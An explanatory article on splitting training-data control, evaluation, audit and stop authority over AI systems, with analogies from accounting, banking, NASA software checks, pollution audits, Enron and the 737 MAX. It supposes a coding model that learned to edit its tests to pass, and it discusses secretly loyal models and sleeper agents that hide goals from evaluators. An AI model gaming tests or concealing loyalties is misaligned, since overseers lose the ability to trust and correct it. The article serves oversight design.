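# Separation of roles in governing an AI system: who controls the data, the evaluation, the audit and the shutdown

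## What are the four functions, and what does separating them mean?

In AI governance, separation of roles means dividing the main powers over an AI system among different people or organisations, so that whoever builds the system is not the only one who checks and approves it. The idea is much older than AI. Accountants apply it to cash, banks to payments and space agencies to flight software, and proposals for AI draw on all three.

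Four functions matter most. *Control of training data* is the power to choose, change, record and disclose what a model is trained on. Training data here includes text, images, the tasks a model practises on, and reward signals, which are the scores that training pushes the model to raise. *Evaluation* is measuring what an AI system can do and how it behaves. *Audit* is checking a company's claims and practices against evidence and a standard, and reporting the result to others. *Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or a running system.

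Stop authority is different from the technical ability to stop a system. An engineer with the right password may be able to shut down a data centre without the authority to do so, and a board may have the authority without knowing whether the shutdown would work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control, which concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

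### One release, step by step

To see how the four functions connect, suppose a developer (the company that trains the system) is about to release a model that writes software. During training, the company's engineers gave the model thousands of programming tasks and rewarded it whenever its program passed a set of automatic tests. On some tasks, the model could also pass by editing the tests. Nobody removed those tasks, so the model learned to edit tests. No one at the company wanted this behaviour; it came from the choice of tasks and rewards.

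An evaluation team now gives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, 500 programming tasks from a held-out test set, which the developer keeps out of training so that scores measure ability and not memory. The model edits the tests on 40 of the 500, or 8%. The developer has publicly promised not to release a model that does this more than 2% of the time.

An auditor asks different questions. Did the team test the same checkpoint the company plans to ship? Were the 500 tasks absent from the training data? Did the team run the evaluation once, or did it run it five times and report the best result? Is the limit still 2%, or did someone raise it to 10% last week? The auditor then reports the answers to people outside the team, such as the board, a regulator, or the public.

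Finally, someone with stop authority holds back the release, and the engineers remove the faulty tasks and train again.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the 500 tasks had leaked into the training data, the rate might have dropped close to zero on those tasks and stayed at 8% everywhere else, and the evaluators could not have detected this from the score alone. Without an audit, an outsider who reads the figure has only the company's word for it. If nobody has the authority to hold back the release, the 8% result cannot affect whether it goes ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that, across the industry, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them.

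### Separation of duties

Separation of duties (or segregation of duties) is the rule that no single person or body may carry out, check and approve the same consequential action. Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties*, an internal policy on handling money, similarly states that an individual should not be able to initiate, approve and review the same action.

Bookkeepers usually keep four jobs apart. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, illustrates them with four clerks. Robert takes cash from customers and carries it to the bank (custody). Angela keeps the accounting records (recording). Michael checks that each day's deposit reached the bank in full and on time (reconciliation). Beth signs cheques and approves transfers between accounts (authorisation). Robert handles customers' payments but cannot change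 the accounting records, and the other three never handle those payments.

The handbook also describes what can happen when one person holds two of these jobs. A cashier who can adjust customers' accounts can pocket a payment and then reduce what the customer owes, so that nothing looks missing. A clerk who both prepares invoices and opens the post can overbill a customer and keep the difference. In each case, the second job lets the employee hide what they did in the first. If the jobs are split, a thief needs either an accomplice or a careless colleague.

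Small offices often cannot separate every duty. The Office of the Washington State Auditor recommends that they use compensating controls, which are extra checks that reduce, but do not remove, the risk left by a missing separation. These include surprise cash counts, compulsory holidays during which a colleague does the work, and having two neighbouring towns review each other's books.

The bookkeeping scheme fits AI fairly well. The developer has custody of the model, evaluation produces a record of how the model behaves, and audit reconciles that record with other evidence. Stop authority is the power to refuse authorisation. But AI has no equivalent of the bank. Michael can compare the town's records with a receipt from the bank, an outside institution that has no reason to favour the town. Nobody outside the developer keeps independent records of a model, so an auditor mostly has to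 check the developer's records against other records the developer holds.

### The maker-checker rule

Banks use a simpler version of the same idea for single transactions. One person, the maker, creates a payment request, and a second person, the checker, approves it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) explains the version that Citi offers its business customers, in which the bank's software holds the payment until a checker releases it. The second check can catch a mistyped account number, a payment that a fraudster has talked an employee into making, a withdrawal by someone using a stolen password, or a theft by the employee. Kayhan advises naming at least three possible checkers for each transaction, so that business does not halt when one is ill. Customers may also set a threshold for second approval, and one person can send any payment below it.

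The rule only works if people follow it. The Reserve Bank of India made maker-checker compulsory for members of its large-value payment system, and it reported that fraudulent transactions had gone through where members did not follow procedures.

Under maker-checker, a bank payment does not go out unless the checker approves it, so the checker shares authority over the payment. Most checks on AI don't work this way. An outside expert who tests a model and sends the developer a worried memo has no such authority, because the release goes ahead unless somebody at the developer decides otherwise.

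### Separation of powers is something else

Separation of duties is related to the constitutional separation of powers, and writers on AI sometimes conflate the two. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for instance, list checks and balances, citing Montesquieu (1748) and James Madison (1788), among fifty precedents, which also include the football referee and the product recall.

The difference is who can undo the arrangement. A constitution divides the general authority of a state among a legislature, an executive and the courts. Each has its own legal standing and its own ways of blocking the others, and none can abolish another by administrative order. A town council that gives the cash to Robert and the ledger to Angela is dividing the steps of one process, and it can merge the two jobs whenever it wants.

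A developer that puts its evaluators and its product engineers in different departments has separated duties in the town council's sense. It gets something closer to a separation of powers only when a law, or a contract that the developer cannot rewrite alone, protects the evaluators' position. Both arrangements can be useful, but a company that announces the first has not necessarily achieved the second, and the word "independent" tends to obscure the difference.

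### When is a checker independent?

Software engineers have a more exact vocabulary for this. For programs whose failure could kill people or destroy a mission, they use independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks that the software matches its specification and does what its users need. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes technical standards, covers the practice in its standard IEEE 1012. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined independence by three parameters. (The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, came out in August 2025, according to IEEE (2025).)

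Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in developing the software and who form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools where they can. Where they must share a tool with the developers, they test the tool first, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both teams.

Managerial independence requires the checkers to belong to a separate organisation from those that build the software and manage the project. They choose what to test, how and when, and can submit findings without the developers' prior approval.

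Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a project short of money can take funds from the people finding its faults.

NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, uses the same three-part test. NASA requires this kind of checking for its highest-stakes projects, including human spaceflight and any project with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion. It also bars the checker from belonging to a company associated with the developer.

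A checker can be independent in one respect but not in others. Suppose a developer hires a small testing firm to look for dangerous abilities in a new model. The firm's staff did not help build the model and they write their own tests, so the firm has technical independence. But the developer picks the topics, allows ten days and must approve the report before anyone else sees it, so the firm lacks managerial independence. The developer also pays the firm and decides whether to hire it again, so the firm lacks financial independence too. The firm may well find a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff missed. It is less likely to find one in an area the developer did not pick, and outsiders may never hear about anything it finds.

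Partial independence is common in practice, even at agencies that take independence seriously. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) examined a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the programme partly funded its checking, so it was not financially independent.

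IEEE therefore describes five arrangements and rates each one on three parameters of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. "Classical" checking, by a separate organisation with its own budget, is rigorous on all three. An "internal" team inside the developer is conditional on all three because it shares the developers' tools, assumptions and budget-holder. An "integrated" team has separate managers and money but works side by side with the developers, so there is some risk of it losing its fresh viewpoint. An "embedded" team is made up of the developer's own staff and is minimal on all three.

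The last label, "embedded", can be confusing because people in AI now use "embedded evaluators" to mean nearly the opposite: outsiders who work inside the developer with access to its internal models, data or staff. In IEEE's terms they would count as integrated, provided that their management and funding are separate from the developer's.

More separation can make checking less useful. The same National Research Council study reported the US Air Force's experience that the further a checking team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. If a developer retrains its model every few weeks, a thorough report on a version it has already replaced may be of little use.

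The three-part test covers a checker's freedom to look and to report, but not its authority to stop anything. A team could pass all three parts and still lack that authority, because the project's managers decide what to do with its findings. A checker may also have the authority to stop a project without being independent.

### Who is checking, and what are they checking?

Inspectors and certifiers also classify checks by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own work, as when a developer's safety team tests the developer's model. A second-party check comes from someone with a direct interest in using the product, such as a hospital testing a model before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is neither the maker nor the user. An outside evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests its system, is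 usually a third party, whether it is a charity, a company or a government institute.

The party label identifies the checker but doesn't show how independent the checker is. The testing firm in the example above is a third party, yet it fails two of the three tests of independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when outsiders assess a leading developer using non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Managerial independence is supposed to give the checker control over timing and scope.

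Any party can carry out an evaluation, which produces a finding about a system, such as "this checkpoint edits the tests on 8% of tasks". An audit produces a finding about a company, such as "the developer tested the version it shipped, and then broke its own 2% limit". To reach that finding, an auditor needs the evaluation result as well as contracts, training records, meeting minutes and interviews with staff.

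Auditing and evaluation overlap, since an audit can include evaluations. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party work that verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous model tests are not enough on their own, because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and corporate governance. A model that a developer uses only internally may never face a release test, but it can still cause harm.

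### Who holds the functions in late 2026

At a typical leading developer, outsiders have gained some role in evaluation and very little in the other functions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. In October, they could find no leading developer that had described who outside the company can stop anything. The table combines their account with that of Brundage and colleagues; individual companies differ in the details.

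| Function | Who holds it | What outsiders can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of training data | The developer | See what the developer chooses to disclose |
| Evaluation | The developer, with outside evaluators that it admits | Run tests, often on terms that the developer can influence |
| Audit | Nobody in full; the developer largely vouches for itself | Work mostly from public information, or negotiate deeper access case by case |
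| Stop authority | The developer | Ask, warn or publish; governments can regulate within their own borders |

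## Why is it risky for one entity to control all four?

When one developer holds all four functions, a dangerous model can pass its checks even if everyone there is honest. The problem can start long before the release decision, when someone chooses what to examine.

### How a bad result becomes a release

The model in the earlier example learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. Its developer chooses which training tasks to filter out, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record these choices, because together they can make a release inevitable before anyone formally decides on it. If nobody commissions an evaluation for test-editing, nobody produces the 8% figure, and an honest board approves the release because the report shows no problem. Even a careful reader of that report is much less likely to notice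 a missing number than a suspicious one.

Suppose the evaluation takes place, and the 40 edits in 500 tasks exceed the company's 2% limit. A manager who controls both the test and the limit can raise the limit, or reclassify 30 of the edits as harmless, which leaves 10, or exactly 2%. There might be a good argument for either change, but someone who already knows the result can look for an argument that supports the outcome they want. Medical researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means writing down before a trial what will count as success. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose doing the same for reviews of AI models.

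Repeating a test can have a similar effect without anyone changing the limit. For example, a model that edits tests on 2.5% of tasks overall should fail, but on a single run of 500 fresh tasks it would pass by luck about 30% of the time. If the developer does five such runs and reports only the best one, the chance of a pass rises above 80%, even though every number the company publishes is genuine.

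A developer that controls publication can also withhold a bad result. Other developers, who may be using similar training tasks, then don't get the warning. If outsiders suspect that the company publishes only its passes, they can also learn very little from a published pass.

Finally, the managers who could delay a release usually also answer for the release date, the revenue and the bill for computing power. That bill can be enormous. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. These managers are certain to feel the effects of a delay right away, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, may come later and would mostly fall on other people. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want releases to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion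 don't depend on the release going ahead.

### Error, motivated judgement and abuse

A release that should have been held back can result from an honest mistake, wishful thinking or a deliberate plan. The cause matters because a safeguard that works well against one may do nothing about another.

Concentrated control makes honest mistakes worse mainly because fewer people look for them. Catching these mistakes takes only a new reviewer. OpenAI's engineers, for example, saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A friendly colleague with different tools might catch such a mistake sooner, and would not need much protection from management.

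Motivated judgement is harder to deal with, because people believe what they are saying. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) quotes James Madison's warning that a man's interest in his own case "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison treats bias as certain and corruption as likely, which seems a reasonable starting point for AI companies too. A second team helps against bias only if it has different incentives, because two teams that both get a bonus at launch will tend to find the same results reassuring.

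*Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) summarises a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an investigator can look for evidence for a decision and evidence for its opposite. The investigator's pay depends on which decision follows, and conflicting evidence leads to no decision. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has no reason to look for evidence for the other, since finding it would only cancel the reward. Two investigators, each responsible for one side, both keep searching if they don't collude. By the same logic, a release team that has found good evidence of safety has little reason to commission a test that might undermine it.

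Deliberate abuse is the hardest case to guard against, because the abuser is trying to defeat the safeguard and may be able to dismiss whoever operates it.

### Secretly loyal models

The most extreme abuse under discussion is an AI system with secret loyalties, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Such a system would appear to put the law and the public good first while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group.

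Government officials or foreign adversaries might try to make an AI model secretly loyal to them, but Davidson and colleagues think that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, especially once AI systems have replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could then direct the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, without any other person needing to know. Those models would design their successors and pass the loyalty on, possibly until armed forces relied on systems descended from them.

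Whoever controls the training data and the training process can introduce the loyalty. If the same person also controls evaluation and audit, nobody else can properly look for it. If only that person can shut the system down, an employee who suspects a problem can do little more than complain. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the training data and the training code as well as the finished model. They also recommend that several independent groups test how well models follow their published rules, and that security hold even against senior executives. Tests of the finished model might not be enough, because a model can hide its real goal until it can act on it. Researchers have already built such "sleeper agents" as demonstrations, and overseers who are technically far behind a developer would find the hidden goal very difficult to detect.

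Davidson and colleagues are warning about future AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as cyber offence and weapons design. They say the risk depends on capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards along the way, but reply that one person cannot remove government oversight alone, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. An internal audit team is a much weaker obstacle if the executive it might expose can disband it.

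### How much does a second check add?

A second check is much less useful if it misses the same faults as the first. If two checks each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². With *p* = 0.2, that is 0.04, or one fault in 25.

Now suppose that a share *β* of each check's misses has a common cause that defeats both checks together, such as a leaked test set or a manager who shelves both reports. This is a common-cause failure, and it happens with probability *βp*. The remaining misses, with probability (1 − *β*)*p* for each check, are unrelated, so they coincide with probability ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The chance that both checks miss is therefore about

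*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the small chance that both kinds of miss occur at once. For three checks, the square becomes a cube. The table shows the results for *p* = 0.2.

| Share of misses with a common cause (*β*) | Both of two checks miss | All of three checks miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
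| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If half of the misses have a common cause (*β* = 0.5), a third check barely helps, and even a hundred checks would still miss one fault in ten. Making the two existing checks less alike, so that *β* falls to 0.25, prevents more misses than adding a third check of the same kind. These numbers are only illustrative, but for the same reason a developer with five internal safety reviews may have much less protection than the count suggests. If one executive can overrule or redirect all five, *β* is close to 1 for any problem that executive would prefer not to find.

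N-version programming offers a way to study how low *β* can go when the checkers really are separate. Different people write several versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. Software engineers once hoped this would make programs much more reliable, on the assumption that versions written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

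Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the programs' answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

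Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Programs from different places also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all 323 of those tests.

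About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They do not think the specification caused the shared faults.

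Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate their result. It concerns one small problem, with programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. It shows that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli made a more general argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which is that where failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version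 programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification.

The experiment suggests a limit to what separating roles can achieve in AI governance. Two testing firms with different owners, managers and budgets may still miss the same problems if their staff learned the same methods from the same papers. Separate ownership means the firms don't answer to the same boss, which should help a good deal against motivated judgement and abuse. The firms also need different methods, and probably staff with different training, to guard against honest error.

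### Does splitting the checkers make collusion harder?

A dishonest developer might try to win over its checkers. Economists have studied the same problem in the regulation of monopolies, and Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) gives the best-known argument for dividing the regulator's job.

In Laffont and Martimort's model, a firm profits from knowing something the government does not, such as how low its costs really are. A regulator may discover the secret and can then report it or accept a bribe to stay quiet. To prevent bribery, the government must pay the regulator at least as much for reporting as the firm would pay for silence, and this costs more when the firm has more to lose. They show that splitting the tasks and the sources of information among several regulators can reduce this cost.

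As an invented example, suppose the firm's secret consists of two facts. Hiding both is worth 100 to the firm, but hiding one is worth only 30 once the other is out. A single regulator who knows both facts can charge the firm up to 100 to stay silent, so the government has to offer a reward of about 100 for honesty. If two regulators each know one fact, and each expects the other to report, the firm will pay neither of them more than 30, so two rewards of 30 are enough. Aubert and Laffont explain that each regulator who reports also makes it harder for the firm to strike a deal with the other, but doesn't take that effect into account when deciding whether to report.

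The saving disappears if the regulators coordinate. If each expects the other to stay silent, the firm can afford to pay each of them far more than 30 to do the same. Aubert and Laffont, writing a year later, say the major weakness of all arguments of this kind is the assumption that the separated regulators don't collude. Perfect collusion would leave the government in the same position as with a single regulator. Aubert and Laffont also warn against having two bodies supervise each other, since this makes it easy to trade favours.

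Laffont and Martimort also assume that the regulators act in their own interests, and that each has different information and cannot learn what the other knows. They assume that the firm would accept the bribe on offer whatever its secret turned out to be. Most importantly for AI, they assume that the government designs the regulators' rewards. A developer that selects and pays its own evaluators and auditors falls outside the model, because the party being inspected controls the rewards. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect the same benefit when a developer hires a second evaluator or auditor on the same terms as the first.

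Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, reach a related conclusion about two monitors of a firm's safety precautions, one that checks them before any accident and one that investigates afterwards. If a single body does both jobs, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, which makes them easier to arrange. If the bodies are separate, the firm and the first monitor have to worry that the second will uncover both the poor precautions and the bribe. An AI developer might conclude that whoever approved a model before release should not lead the inquiry when something goes wrong.

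Having more officials is not better in every model. Hiriart and colleagues discuss a 1993 paper by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials set their bribes separately and the firm pays too many. Hiriart and colleagues reply that the model takes the amount at stake as given and leaves out any government response, but they accept that the result might be convincing where institutions are weak.

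### The case against separation

The maxim that nobody should be judge in their own case has a long history in English law. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), a court held that a college of physicians with the power to punish unlicensed practice could not be judge, minister and party at once. A developer that trains, tests and approves its own model is in a similar position. Vermeule, however, thinks the maxim is a misleading half-truth and that public law constantly departs from it, often for good reasons. Legislators set their own salaries, judges rule on the limits of judicial power, and government agencies routinely write rules, prosecute violations and decide the resulting cases.

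Vermeule argues that sometimes no impartial judge exists. Whoever gets the power will have an interest in how it is used, so taking it from one self-interested body gives it to another. This objection partly applies to AI. Governments are the natural candidates to hold the authority to stop a system, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and in some cases have investments in them. A rival developer would have the expertise to judge a model but also an obvious reason to want it delayed.

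In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one would sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence or what Vermeule calls energy, meaning how motivated and active institutions are. Vermeule therefore recommends optimal precautions against self-dealing, which may fall well short of the maximum.

The expertise argument is strong in AI. The person most likely to suspect that a model edits its tests is the engineer who noticed that some of the training tasks allowed it. An outside evaluator with ten days and no access to those tasks has to rediscover the problem. An engineer who is responsible for the whole system also has a reason to keep investigating a strange result, whereas a specialist responsible for one step may complete it correctly and look no further.

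Responsibility can also become unclear. The evaluator measured 8% and reported it. The auditor confirmed that the measurement was sound, the board assumed that the auditor would have objected to anything serious, and the model was released. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour outside checks but worry that committees can obscure who made a decision, and they want a named person to be responsible for each consequential one.

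Hand-offs fail for duller reasons as well, such as an unread email or a report about the wrong checkpoint. Suppose a developer halts a dangerous model only if four things happen: the people who control the training data disclose the faulty tasks, the evaluator detects the behaviour, the auditor reports it accurately, and the person with stop authority acts. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are unrelated, all four work only 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%. (If the failures tend to occur together, the figure is higher, but it cannot exceed 90%.)

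A single company that does everything avoids those hand-offs. If its staff would notice the fault 95% of the time, concentrated control is more reliable than the chain as long as the company acts on more than about 69% of the faults it notices. So the argument for this kind of separation depends largely on how often a developer would ignore the faults it finds. Outsiders can hardly estimate that while the developer controls the evidence.

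Vermeule's objection defeats any argument that rests only on the fact that the developer is evaluating its own system. A critic must also show that someone else could do the evaluation and that the result would be better overall. But the objection doesn't show that present arrangements are the best available. A developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to have its engineers help with an evaluation, but a much weaker reason to let them set the pass mark afterwards.

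### When do parallel checks beat a chain?

Most of the loss in the 66% example comes from arranging the checkers in a chain, where any one of them can break the process. Several checkers could instead examine the system separately, with any one of them able to hold it back. If four such checkers each catch 90% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If half of their misses have a common cause, about 5% of faults get past all four, still far fewer than the 34% that get through the chain.

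Knight and Leveson describe a real system of this type, in which Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals in the Gothenburg area. Whenever the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. This works because a red signal is safe. Stopping a train unnecessarily makes it late, which is better than risking a crash.

Parallel checks can lead to more false alarms. If each of four checkers wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 19% of safe models will draw at least one objection. Requiring all four to object before a model is stopped would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but a single careless checker could then let a dangerous model through. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the rule used at rocket launches, where one "no-go" is enough to stop the launch.

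Parallel checks work better than a chain of hand-offs when each checker can get the evidence and call a stop without waiting for the others, when the checkers mostly miss problems for different reasons, and when a mistaken stop does much less harm than a missed danger. Delaying the release of a new model will often meet the last condition. Shutting down a system that a hospital is already using may not, because the shutdown itself could hurt people.

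Some steps have to stay in sequence, since an auditor cannot verify an evaluation that nobody has run. But a company can shorten the chain by having the evaluator report directly to the person with stop authority and send the auditor a copy. Two steps then have to work for someone to act on a dangerous result. If each works 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time, and the auditor can still raise the alarm if the evaluator's message doesn't arrive.

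## What happened in other industries when checkers were made independent?

Outsiders can hardly measure how often an AI developer would ignore or hide a bad result, but economists have measured something similar for factories. Finance, aviation and nuclear power have also had to reconsider who hires, pays or manages their checkers, usually after a disaster. In most of these cases, who paid the checkers and who could replace them mattered more than their official status.

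### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A court had introduced pollution audits there in 1996. Each factory with high pollution potential hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, sample the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

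On paper, these auditors were independent outsiders. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000. An auditor charging the going rate could not afford to take all the samples, so many auditors presumably made up some of their readings.

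### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor that it had to use. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

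Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to some of the factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

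| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' pass rate over colleges' pass rate, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% for dust shows.

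Some auditing firms (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second) worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system. The new system therefore led firms that already knew how to do an honest audit to do one, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

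### Did the factories get cleaner?

Some factories under the new system cut their pollution, but not all did. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

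Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely to follow. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions in pollution. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when readings were below one and a half times the limit.

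### How much of this was independence?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because they were introduced together. Random assignment and the central pool made auditors more independent of the factories. The back-checks and the bonus instead let someone else catch bad auditors and reward good ones.

There are hints that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks mattered. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. Under the old system, firms that had recently had a surprise back-check also reported more accurately. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the evidence on back-checks tentative.

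Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform would be weak alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would choose lenient ones even if all auditors earned a flat fee. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling. Auditors who were paid more but not supervised could simply keep the extra money. Auditors who faced back-checks but relied on factories for work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

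The researchers put the package's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Rating agencies and Enron's auditor

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies earned most of their fees from the companies and banks that issued the bonds. A bank selling a bundle of mortgages could go to a rival agency if it disliked a rating, so a strict agency risked losing business.

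Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) looked at one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang's result suggests that expertise alone does not solve the problem, since the agency already employed a team that judged the securities more accurately.

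Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work. When one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Andersen was a separate company with qualified staff, but a harsh audit could have cost it about $52 million a year.

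The reforms that followed changed less than one might expect, because customers still pay the auditors and rating agencies that assess them. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board to inspect and discipline auditors, restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of directors outside management. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had also asked for companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's old system had such a rule, and it clearly wasn't enough. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge fees up front, which made their income less dependent on whether the issuer liked the grade.

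### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. They act for the FAA, but the manufacturers pay them and company managers influence their careers.

Boeing certified the 737 MAX this way. Its new software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

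A US House committee investigated the crashes, and its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In that survey, 39% of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

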